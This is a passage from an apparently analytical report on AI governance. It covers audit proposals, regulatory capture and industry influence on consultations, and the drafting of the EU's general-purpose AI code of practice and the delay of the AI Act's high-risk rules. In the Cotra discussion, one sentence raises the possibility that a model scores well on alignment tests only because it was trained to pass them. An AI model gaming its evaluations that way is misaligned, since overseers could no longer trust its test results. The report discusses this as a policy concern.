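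One reason Garcia and Siegel Singh give for relying on private auditors is that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies and left them more open to partisan influence. One of these decisions, *Loper Bright* (2024), ended courts' deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. But the clearinghouse would also be a federal body, so a president who could pressure an agency could presumably pressure it too. It would help if its rules for accrediting and assigning auditors were public and auditors could challenge its decisions in court.

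A separate proposal in Tech Policy Press calls for a fund for independent assessors. To be eligible, assessors would need, among other things, strong internal security and a record of testing AI systems for weaknesses. Industry, academics and non-profits would help write the eligibility rules. An independent manager would run the fund, partly to avoid the antitrust problems that can arise when competitors pool money.

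Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, questions an assumption behind all these plans, doubting that auditors would have something definite to check. Companies do not make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and researchers have no settled method for measuring it. When a model does well on a test of its alignment, it may be hard to tell whether training has only taught it to do well on such tests. AI auditors may have to rely on judgment, whereas an accountant can compare a company's books with its bank statements. Cotra therefore thinks the evidence itself should be public, so that many researchers can use it to develop standards.

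Her argument explains why METR's redactions matter more than similar redactions in an established field would. It does not justify publishing everything, because some evidence would help attackers or speed up competitors. A clearinghouse could reduce this conflict between openness and confidentiality by assigning two or three teams to the same confidential evidence and publishing their disagreements. Readers would still have to trust the teams, but they would not depend on a single one.

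### Self-government and the strong

A broader objection is that self-government gives more power to those who already have it. Teubner cites the legal scholar Richard Abel, who warned that replacing formal law with informal arrangements can reinforce unequal power. Larkfield writes its own framework, employs the people who understand it, and decides which evidence is too sensitive to publish, while a hospital can read the framework only once it is finished. Parker also warns that rules groups make for themselves may be "insular, parochial and self-interested".

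Teubner replies that reflexive law does not accept the existing distribution of power. His best example is labour law, where legislators decide who may bargain for workers, which procedures both sides must follow and what powers each has. They try to balance bargaining strength but leave wages and conditions to the negotiations. If an employer refuses a request for safer machinery, a union that may lawfully strike can do far more about it than an individual worker can.

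Teubner was less confident about consumers, who are scattered and hard to organise. Efforts to build up their bargaining power had "not fared so well". German law supported bodies that test products, advise buyers and represent their interests, but Teubner accepted that the strategy fails when inequalities of power and information are too great to correct. Judges could then use broad standards such as good faith to impose the terms that fairer bargaining might have produced. That comes close to deciding the result for the parties, which reflexive law was supposed to avoid, and it supports Parker's view that each kind of law depends on the other.

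People whom AI agents might harm are more like consumers than factory workers. They seldom know one another, and many have no contract with the developer. Developers' employees are better placed, since they know what happens inside the company and their skills are scarce. SB 53 protects safety staff from retaliation when they report serious dangers, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report internally. This gives those employees some power, but hospitals and patients gain little from it directly.

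Legislators could help hospitals more by changing what happens when negotiations fail. Suppose Larkfield and a hospital association are negotiating security rules for AI agents. If Larkfield can release its agents without an agreement, it loses nothing by refusing every request. If the law instead bars agents from hospital systems until the two sides agree, Larkfield needs the association's consent to enter a valuable market. The association could then ask for access to test results, or for money to hire an engineer who can read them. The legislature would not have to write any technical requirements, but it would have to pass the ban despite lobbying by developers.

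## Whether consultation lets companies steer AI rules

A legislature that wanted to give hospitals more power in dealing with AI developers would probably consult the developers before voting, and agencies also consult them when writing rules. There is good evidence that AI companies take an active part in policymaking and have close contact with policymakers, but much less evidence about what they gain from it.

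### What would prove capture

Suppose an agency proposes that developers report every case in which an AI agent enters another organisation's computer system. Larkfield asks the agency to require reports only of cases that cause harm, and the final rule does so. This change alone does not prove capture. Hospitals may have asked for the same change because they did not want hundreds of reports about trivial log-ins, or officials may have decided on it before Larkfield wrote to them.

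The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014) that several generations of scholars have treated evidence that an agency's decisions tended to follow an industry's wishes as proof of capture. Few of them could rule out that the agency was properly representing the people it regulates, or that the industry and the public happened to want the same thing.

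In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) set three conditions for a finding of capture. A critic must give a falsifiable account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

In an 1892 letter, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, though that supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would come to see things as the railways did. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of early capture. But it only records what one observer with a stake in the matter predicted, and the commission's decisions would be much better evidence.

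Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases because intent is hard to show, but they think false diagnoses are more common. They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry pressure makes a rule worse, but the public is still better off than with no rule. Dickinson's remedy of having fewer special rules to capture therefore makes the most sense where capture is strong.

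*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture more simply, as an outcome that goes against the public interest and that industry brought about through a particular channel of influence.

The first part is difficult to apply to AI because people disagree about what the public interest requires. The experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues named 14 goals for AI regulation, including innovation, community empowerment and legal certainty. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests judging rules against the intent of their statutes. If the statute behind the reporting rule was meant to give early warning, a rule that requires reports only after harm departs from that intent. But much American AI policy consists of voluntary frameworks and guidance, often without a detailed statute to compare them to.

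### What experts and news reports describe

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, research organisations and civil society, mostly in the United States. The researchers did not contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. The interviewer showed each expert a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which were most relevant to AI.

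| Channel | What companies do | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Influence which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, meet officials and hold events for them | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence researchers, who may then influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for technical or social standing | 7 |
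| Donations and gifts | Give money or favours to elected officials | 4 |
| Information overload | Send officials more than they can assess | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction | Deliberately slow down official work | 1 |

Companies can steer a consultation by setting its agenda, without saying anything false. One expert compared debating technical details with AI companies to debating strategy with the military, which has better statistics and can always produce more. A patients' group may have a lot to say about who should bear the risk when an AI agent fails, but it will have much less to say if the discussion is about how to calculate the agent's error rate.

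Most of the experts worried that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to limit competition, which is one of Dickinson's main concerns. Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI.

The counts reflect what informed outsiders believed in early 2024, when hardly any rules on general-purpose AI existed. They do not measure how often companies used each channel or whether it worked. The sample was small and not random, and the list may have prompted some of the answers.

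Birhane and colleagues defined 27 mechanisms of capture and searched for them in 100 news articles. They took 25 articles from a collection that researchers had built while following the subject, and the other 75 from Reuters's coverage around three international AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025. They counted 249 instances and found at least one in 89 of the articles.

These numbers depend heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from the researchers' collection but in only 3 per cent of those from Reuters. Neither figure is a good guide to how much lobbying there is, because successful private lobbying may never reach a newspaper. The labels were also hard to apply. Two people labelled each article, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed each disagreement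 and dropped any label they could not agree on.

Many of the 27 mechanisms would not meet either definition of capture. For example, exaggerating what AI can do and publicly complaining about unfair rules are included even if no official was persuaded. Birhane and colleagues say they do not measure how much capture occurs and cannot link the mechanisms to regulatory outcomes. The study is a useful list of things to investigate, but the count alone cannot support their conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency.

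### Who shaped the Senate hearings

Legislators also consult by inviting witnesses to testify at hearings. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach grouped 15 hours of testimony by theme and identified three ideas that industry witnesses often put forward and senators took up: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American AI companies advance American values.

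Senators sometimes repeated the witnesses' claims without their caveats. At the first hearing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI might one day help cure cancer, but that the company's current systems could not. At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caveat.

However, similar language does not show who influenced whom. Leach quotes William Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, saying that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and then quotes Senator Cory Booker using the same image, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. The largest estimate of AI's value that Leach quotes, at least $14 quadrillion, came from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

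Technology companies were the largest group of witnesses, at about half. Leach writes that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry and puts industry's share at ten of sixteen, but 21 people testified. In the first five hearings, eight of the 17 witnesses came from technology companies, and Leach classes two academics as partly industry. Three more represented publishers and broadcasters, whose commercial interests differ from those of AI developers.

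### Information capture

*Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), by the legal scholar Wendy Wagner, describes a more specific way for companies to steer rules. In information capture, they control a regulator's decisions through the volume and complexity of the information they supply to it.

American rulemaking procedure gives companies a reason to submit a lot of material. An agency that proposes a rule generally has to invite comments and consider them before issuing the final version. *Rulemaking in the Shade*, by Wagner and co-authors, points out that the data in these comments goes on the public record and can later support a court challenge to the rule. In *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, Holm and Goodwin (2025) describe research in which organised groups tended to submit massive comments that seemed aimed at "packing the record" for later lawsuits.

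Suppose Larkfield submits 400 pages containing 60 accurate objections. If an official needs half a day to answer each one, answering them all takes 30 working days. An engineer at the hospital association who reads ten pages an hour needs a full working week to read the document before writing a reply. If the association gives up, officials will hear about the technical questions only from Larkfield.

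Wei and colleagues use "information capture" more broadly, to also include agenda-setting and withholding information. Their interviews suggest withholding may be the bigger problem in AI. Nine interviewees mentioned it, and only one mentioned overload, citing the many industry comments on a NIST framework for managing AI risks. A developer can influence a regulator by withholding data about its models.

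Companies can also use technical information to change what kind of oversight officials consider. In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that technical claims about AI safety can divert oversight into voluntary standards that favour AI companies. Larkfield might offer the agency a method for measuring whether an AI agent is safe, and suggest that the agency recommend it to developers instead of requiring them to report incidents. Even if the method were excellent, hospitals would lose the benefit of mandatory incident reporting.

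Talk of safety could well divert regulators from imposing duties on companies, but concern about safety has also led to binding law. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act both impose duties on developers because of the dangers of advanced models. To show that talk of safety had diverted a particular agency, a critic would need evidence that officials were prepared to impose a duty but dropped it because of a company's technical claims.

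### The evidence in comments on AI

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) is the most detailed test so far of whether companies use comments on American AI policy for information capture. The researchers selected 40 dockets, which are public files on proposed rules or requests for information, from ten federal agencies. Each was strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. The dockets had attracted 13,698 comments, of which the researchers kept 2,664.

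They used a language model to extract the citations from each comment and checked its accuracy on about a hundred comments they had annotated by hand. They then sorted the cited sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. Finally, they estimated how many sources each type of commenter would cite in a comment of the same length, adjusting for differences between dockets and for organisations that commented more than once.

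The figures in the first column of figures below are the researchers' estimate for a typical business comment multiplied by their ratio for each other group. The last two columns compare each group's use of research and legal sources with businesses' use, again for comments of equal length.

| Commenter | Sources cited in a comment of typical length | Research articles (business = 1) | Legal sources (business = 1) |
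|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 4.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Individual | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Trade association or coalition | 6.7 | 1.1 (uncertain) | 3.3 |
| Government | 8.6 | 5.6 | 2.8 (uncertain) |
| Civil society | 9.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| University | 9.6 | 8.2 | 1.2 (uncertain) |

"Uncertain" means the group may not really differ from businesses. Universities, governments and civil society groups all cited much more research than businesses did. The detailed results also clearly show that civil society groups cited more law than businesses. The paper's abstract says the same of universities and governments, but the detailed results don't clearly support this. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited the most law.

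Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the view that public comments alone are a means of information capture. Their results count against a simple version of the theory, in which companies put more research in their comments than anyone else does. But the study is a weaker test of Wagner's version, which is about volume, because the researchers held the length of comments constant.

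By the study's estimates, a comment that is twice as long contains about 2.4 times as many citations, so a business that wrote twice as much as a university would cite roughly as many sources. Businesses also submitted 709 of the comments, more than any other group. An official who has to read everything will care about the total amount of material, and a company with a large legal department can write a lot.

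The researchers counted trade associations separately from companies. They suggest that companies may send fairly informal comments and leave the legal arguments to their associations. If so, the small number of citations in a business comment is a poor measure of how well the industry as a whole has made its case.

Citations are also an imperfect measure of evidence. If Larkfield describes an unpublished test in its comment, officials may learn something important that only Larkfield could tell them, but the test does not count as a citation. If Larkfield links to a technical report on its own site, the report may count as a website rather than as research. Websites made up 54 per cent of all citations, and the researchers acknowledge not knowing what those websites contain.

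Tran and colleagues also looked at how often commenters cited their own organisation's work. They had expected businesses to do this more than others, as an earlier study had found for the food industry, but they found no reliable difference between the groups. Thirty-eight organisations accounted for 55 per cent of these citations: thirteen civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. The researchers suggest that any risk of information capture through comments may come more from such organisations than from industry as a whole. These organisations resemble Galanter's repeat players, although most are not companies.

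The study's title refers to the political scientist Roger Pielke's distinction between honest brokers, who give officials evidence that keeps several options open, and issue advocates, who use evidence to narrow the choice. Tran and colleagues call civil society groups honest brokers because these groups cited every type of source more often than businesses did. But a campaign group can cite many kinds of sources in support of a single demand. The researchers accept that their data do not record which options a comment supports, so their evidence does not establish that these groups are honest brokers.

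### What the excluded comments hide

Tran and colleagues removed 10,452 comments, about three-quarters of the total, because they were less than two pages long. Individuals had written at least 8,327 of these, and nearly all the rest were form letters. The researchers also removed near-identical longer comments from organised campaigns. For example, an artist and the owner of a small animation business used almost the same text to object to proposed copyright exemptions for AI companies.

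There were good reasons for these exclusions. Short comments seldom cite anything, and Holm and Goodwin report that individuals tend to send mass comments with little new information. Earlier research had also found that mass comments have little measurable influence on final rules. But the results for individuals therefore describe only the few who wrote at length. A study of this kind would leave out a nurse who explains in three sentences how two hundred appointments disappeared, though she may tell an agency more than someone who sends ten pages with thirty citations.

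*Why Study Public Participation in Bureaucratic Policymaking* defends organised campaigns on the grounds that influencing national policy takes an organised group's resources, so any say ordinary people have in agencies' decisions comes through such campaigns. On this view, Tran and colleagues left out the main form of public participation. Their study can compare the evidence that organisations supply, but it cannot show whether agencies listen to the public.

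It also cannot show whether agencies listen to the organisations. Many of the AI dockets have not yet led to a regulation, so Tran and colleagues had no outcomes to test influence against. Officials may ignore a well-researched comment from a university and act on a two-page letter from a developer, although 115 former regulators from the US Environmental Protection Agency said in a survey that they valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

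### Who changes final rules

Studies of influence on final rules mostly concern industries other than AI, and they disagree. Some early studies found little sign of disproportionate business influence. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) later examined more than 30 American rules from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 comments on them. It found that businesses had an important influence on the final rules and that other commenters did not. Businesses also had more influence when they made up a larger share of the commenters.

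Political attention can limit this influence. In *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations*, Yackee (2006) analysed 40 rules and 1,444 comments from interest groups, and found that attention from Congress constrained the groups' influence but attention from the president did not. If the same is true of AI, companies may find it easier to influence an obscure technical definition than a rule that is in the news.

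Companies can also try to influence a rule after an agency has drafted it, by lobbying the White House office that reviews important rules before agencies issue them. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 regulations that went through this review. Lobbying was associated with changes to the rules, and a change was more likely when only business groups had lobbied, but not when only public interest groups had.

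According to The Regulatory Review's *OIRA’s Impact on Rulemaking* (2020), the two researchers used plagiarism software to compare the draft that each agency sent for review with the rule it finally issued. This shows that the text changed, but not whether it changed in the way the lobbyists wanted. Public interest groups lobbied without opposition in only a few cases, so the comparison with them is weak.

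By contrast, Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) analysed 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no change to the rule's binding text. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record they can defend in court while keeping control of the decision.

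The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?*, an earlier study of rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42 per cent of the issues that commenters raised. They did so more than half the time when a comment asked only for clearer wording, but much less often when it asked for a change of substance. They answered legal objections in the most detail but rarely changed policy because of them.

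These results make it risky to treat a citation as a sign of influence. Kinnard (2026), in *Why Comment?*, studied comments from members of Congress on rules proposed by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. Kinnard measured responsiveness by whether the final rule cited a comment. By that measure, the commission was no more responsive to powerful members, such as committee chairs, than to others, but it was more responsive to better comments. Love's work suggests, however, that many of those citations changed nothing.

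Love's figures are still compatible with the finding of a bias towards business. Suppose an agency cites 30 requests from Larkfield and makes changes in response to ten of them, and cites three from the hospital association and makes one change. Both were refused two-thirds of the time, but Larkfield obtained ten times as many changes. One of those changes could also matter more than all the others combined, for example if it limited the rule to incidents that cause harm. A success rate that counts all requests equally would not reflect either difference.

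Generalising from one agency to another is also risky. In a later study that covers the Federal Communications Commission among others, Wagner concludes that deliberation with outside participants influences rules and that agencies vary substantially. US AI policy involves many agencies with different habits, and the 1990s rules in the older studies may be a poor guide to any of them.

### What data would settle it

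Companies have a strong presence wherever researchers have looked, but studies disagree about what comments achieve. Tran and colleagues found that businesses supply less evidence than other organisations, while Yackee and Yackee found that businesses are the ones that get rules changed. Both findings could hold for AI if officials respond to something other than cited evidence, such as the threat of a lawsuit, a company's technical standing, facts that only the company has, or arguments it makes in private meetings.

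To find out whether consultation lets companies steer AI rules, researchers would need to trace individual requests as a rule is written. They would need each dated draft, a record of every meeting and call, and a list of what each participant asked for, including requests that failed. Successive public drafts, such as those of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, provide only part of this evidence. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought the stage before any draft exists might be the most important, because it determines how officials see the problem.

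With those records, a researcher could look for changes that only companies requested, that officials made after hearing from them, and that weakened the statute's purpose. In the Larkfield case, capture would be a reasonable conclusion if the first draft covered all intrusions, the hospitals opposed limiting it to harmful ones, and officials adopted the limit after two private meetings without giving a good reason. That conclusion would not be reasonable if an internal draft already contained the limit before Larkfield contacted officials. Selznick's evidence on the TVA's land policy comes closer to this standard than anything yet published on comments about AI rules.

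An agency could also run an experiment in which its staff read the comments on a proposed rule and recommend a response to each, with a random half of the staff seeing the comments without names or letterheads. If staff who saw the names recommended more concessions to large developers than staff who did not, the companies' standing would explain part of their success. If the two groups made the same recommendations, researchers would have more reason to examine the companies' arguments and the private meetings. The experiment could not detect any influence companies had on the proposal before the consultation opened.

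## Whether quickly changing rules can keep legal safeguards

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is one of the few sets of AI rules that outsiders can follow from draft to draft. Its drafters meant it to be participatory and easy to update. About a thousand people and organisations took part, and the Commission published three drafts and a final version within eight months.

The code is soft law, meaning rules that are not legally binding but still affect what people do, often because officials are more lenient with those who follow them. Officials can usually write soft law faster than a statute because they skip parts of the legislative procedure. Some of those parts only cause delay, but others give people notice of a change, reasons for it, and a way to challenge it.

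### What the AI Act left to the code

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but gives little detail on how. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, describe the code of practice as a way to help companies comply while outside bodies write technical standards. Detailed requirements in the Act itself would soon have gone out of date, so there was good reason to put them elsewhere.

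It is less clear why legislators chose a voluntary code. Neither the Parliament nor the member states' governments had one in their versions of the Act. The code is the most participatory part of the Act, but it was added at the least open stage, during closed negotiations in late 2023. This apparently happened after Italy, France and Germany circulated a paper that opposed "un-tested norms" for these models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation". France had a domestic developer to consider, Mistral, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Birhane and colleagues mention that Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became a shareholder in Mistral and an adviser to it. None of this proves that the companies got the clause they wanted, but no public record gives the negotiators' reasons.

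### Who took part

The AI Office invited applications on 30 July 2024. Companies had to operate in the EU or plan to, civil society groups needed a presence there and a legitimate interest, and academics had to show relevant expertise. An opening consultation drew 427 submissions, and nearly 1,000 people attended the first online meeting in September. By the end, the Commission counted more than 1,400 stakeholders and 1,600 responses to the drafts.

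Thirteen independent experts, whom the AI Office chose and did not pay, chaired four working groups and wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Unlike a standards committee, they did not need consensus, and they sometimes adopted rules that many participants opposed. According to the European Commission, participants could comment during meetings or in writing within two weeks. The timetable was tight because the Act required a finished code by 2 May 2025. The chairs published the 36-page first draft on a Thursday, and the working groups discussed it the following week, according to the Commission's *Second draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. A small patients' group would have had one weekend to read the draft before that week began.

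Model developers also had their own workshops with the chairs, including one before the first draft. Everyone else mostly spoke to the chairs in large online meetings. If a thousand participants were divided evenly into four groups, each person would have less than 30 seconds to speak in a two-hour meeting.

There are good reasons to hold workshops for developers, but they don't justify denying similar workshops to groups that know how discrimination or copyright infringement affects people. The Act says developers may "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society may "support the process". Developers are also the only ones who have to meet the obligations, and they know the technology best. Chairs could meet anyone else who asked. Goethe University Frankfurt's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert* records the meetings of one co-chair, the law professor Alexander Peukert,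 on the copyright rules.

Some critics also distrusted the consultancies that the Commission had hired to help the chairs with the drafting. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, said the consultancies had conflicts of interest and planned to complain to the European Ombudsman. The Ombudsman investigates maladministration by EU institutions but cannot order them to do anything.

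The participants were therefore numerous but not balanced. It is much harder to establish whether the developers' extra access changed the text. Someone asked through AsktheEU, a website for requesting EU documents, for lists of the participants in each round. The chairs could answer many of the remaining questions, but they signed a declaration that forbids them from disclosing details of the drafting before July 2030 without the AI Office's written approval.

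### Fundamental rights from draft to draft

Participants disagreed sharply about which risks a developer must assess. Suppose hundreds of hospitals use Larkfield's model to sort patients' requests, and the model gives lower priority to people with foreign names. Larkfield's duty to look for this problem would have changed as the chairs revised the code.

| Version | How the code treated large-scale discrimination | What Larkfield would have to do |
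|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | On the main list of systemic risks | Assess it |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Still on the main list, but only if illegal | Assess it if illegal |
| Third draft, March 2025 | On a separate list of risks for potential consideration | Nothing, unless it chose to |
| Final code, July 2025 | An example of a risk to fundamental rights, which developers must consider when they identify systemic risks | Consider it, then decide whether it is systemic |

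The final code omits discrimination from its list of four risks that every signatory to its safety chapter must treat as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

The Act supports arguments both for and against treating discrimination as a systemic risk. It defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Older and weaker models discriminate too, so a drafter could conclude in good faith that discrimination belongs elsewhere, such as in the Act's rules on AI in hiring. But the same definition mentions negative effects on fundamental rights. In March 2025, several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected that a code could not make the Act's requirements optional.

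Birhane and colleagues argue that the code "was diluted at each stage until protections for human rights were made optional". That fits the third draft, but the final version restored a duty to consider fundamental rights. This version is still weaker than the first draft, because Larkfield could consider discrimination, decide that it is not systemic, and do nothing more. The Parliament's lead members on the Act called the final code "a compromise that retains core protections", despite what they described as intense lobbying.

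The chairs and the Commission mostly defended the process in their published replies. In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs said they were trying to make their work as transparent and accessible as possible, and asked for more time to consult. The European Commission's *Third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* describes each draft as a work in progress that reflected the views of around 1,000 stakeholders. Citing those views is a weak answer to a complaint about one provision, because the stakeholders wanted different things.

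The move to an optional list reduced developers' work and came during what *The AI Act's GPAI Code* describes as increasing political pressure. But the move is also consistent with an honest reading of the Act, and without records of who asked for it, there is not enough evidence to conclude that the chairs gave in to pressure. The partial reversal is easier to judge because it brought the code closer to the Act's own wording after public objections, which is what publishing drafts is supposed to make possible.

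### Who signed, and what a signature is worth

Twenty-six companies initially signed the code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Meta refused, objecting that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It could do this because the code, originally a single document, had become three separate chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission accepted the partial signature but said xAI must show by other means that it met its transparency and copyright obligations.

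On 1 August 2025, a day before developers' obligations took effect, the AI Office and a board of member state representatives published their conclusion that the code was adequate. Signatories can now cite it as evidence of compliance. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the Commission promised signatories a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty. The Commission will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, and may reduce a fine for a company that kept them. A company that does not sign must explain its own method of complying and can expect more requests for information.

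Signing the code gives a company less legal protection than meeting a harmonised standard, which a recognised European body writes at the Commission's request. If Larkfield met such a standard, the AI Office would have to presume that it had complied with the Act, whereas if it follows the code, the Office may still decide that it has broken the Act. European Parliament Research reports that the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, so the code is likely to stay in use for much longer than a stopgap would.

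Meta refused to sign the code and kept its access to the European market, which shows that the code is voluntary in practice. Other companies had good reasons to sign even if they disliked parts of the text. In *From Code to Compliance*, Soder and Prović (2025) expected the code's success to depend on the political will and institutional capacity to enforce it. The Commission can now fine developers, but those with models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance (Verfassungsblog, *The GPAI Code of Practice*, 2025).

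### The energy exemption and outside review

A smaller provision led to a clearer conflict with the Act, which requires developers to keep up-to-date information about the energy their models consume, including during development. The code seems to excuse them in some cases. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*, reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained to the Ombudsman that an exemption for missing energy data violated the Act and made its transparency duty unenforceable.

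Lagodinsky had first asked the Commission to bring the code into line with the Act. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, the Commission answered that it could decide only whether the code as a whole was adequate. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in February 2026 and asked the Commission to explain why it could not assess individual parts.

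The Commission's answer is hard to accept. The Act requires the AI Office and the board to assess whether a code covers developers' obligations, which they cannot do without looking at individual provisions. Even if the Commission is not allowed to rewrite the code, it could tell developers that it will apply the Act where the two conflict.

If the Commission's view is right, nobody has to justify any particular clause. The chairs wrote the exemption, but they had no legal authority and have promised confidentiality. The companies signed a text they had not written. The Commission approved it, but says it could only accept or reject the text as a whole. A minister who proposed the same exemption in a bill would have had to defend it in parliament.

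In October 2026, the European Ombudsman closed the inquiry and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the AI Act's objectives for energy consumption data, but did not issue a binding order (*Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). That is weak review, although the complaint did make the Commission take a public position.

Getting a case before a court would probably be harder. EU courts can annul only acts intended to have legal effects, and the Commission could argue that a voluntary code has none. Larkfield could dispute the code's meaning if it challenged a fine, but a patients' group that thinks the code lets Larkfield ignore discrimination has no fine to challenge. Nobody appears to have taken the code to court.

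Lagodinsky suggested that the Commission approve the code through an implementing act, a formal decision that it adopts under the supervision of member states. This would give the code "general validity" across the EU, give courts a formal act to review, and make the Commission clearly responsible for the contents. It would also add a step each time the code changed, but that may be a small drawback because the code is not especially quick to change anyway. Writing it took over eleven months from the first call for participants, and reviews are due at least every two years, which is slow compared with the pace of AI progress that METR measured.

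The Commission has nevertheless used the method again. In June 2026, it published a second voluntary code, this one on how companies should label deepfakes and other AI-generated content (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*).

### The delay of the high-risk rules

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Parliament approved this law seven months later, in June 2026. Amending the binding AI Act thus took less time than writing the voluntary code, though amending a text is easier than writing a new one.

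The main change concerns high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. The new dates below come from European Parliament Research.

| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
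| At least one supervised testing scheme in each member state | August 2026 | August 2027 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by certain systems already on the market | August 2026 | December 2026 |

The law also simplified obligations for smaller organisations, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, a summary by the public policy scholar Philip Haynes. The law's new bans on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026. It did not delay the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models.

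The stated reason for the delay, that the technical standards were not ready, is specific and outsiders can check it. The Commission had asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for the standards in 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 had produced one harmonised standard, on quality management. Without a standard, a hospital supplier can still comply with a general duty to make its system accurate, but it has to guess how accurate is enough. Postponing that duty serves the Act's purpose if the standards arrive and companies then follow them.

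The Commission originally proposed a trigger of the kind Skladany recommends. The duties would have started six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, and by December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest. The final law keeps only the dates, which is probably an improvement. Companies help write the standards, so under the trigger a company that wanted more time could have gained it by arguing over the text. Fixed dates remove that incentive and give officials less discretion. They don't address the earlier delays, and there is no good evidence that companies caused those on purpose.

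The standards process has its own problem with openness. The European Ombudsman examined a complaint about how the Commission ensures transparency and accountability in AI standards. She found no maladministration on 25 November 2026, according to a case record published with a reply from the European Commission (2026). Two days later, she announced that she still wanted the Commission to improve transparency in the standards organisations (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

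### Less consultation on grounds of urgency

The Commission's own rules normally require it to hold a public consultation and carry out an impact assessment, which compares the likely effects of several options, before it proposes a major law. An agreement between the EU institutions, quoted by the European Ombudsman, adds that the Commission "will consult as widely as possible" when it prepares an impact assessment. For the AI omnibus, the Commission issued a call for evidence but did not carry out a full assessment. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*, written as negotiations on the AI proposal were ending, concluded that it was too late for a proper one.

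The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) examined similar shortcuts in three other areas (sustainability duties for companies, migrant smuggling and farm policy) and found that the shortcomings together amounted to maladministration. The Commission had called all three sets of proposals urgent, but for very different reasons, including the changing priorities of its own leaders. The Ombudsman observed that this reading would let the Commission's leadership treat any situation as urgent. Other Commission departments had less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the sustainability proposal.

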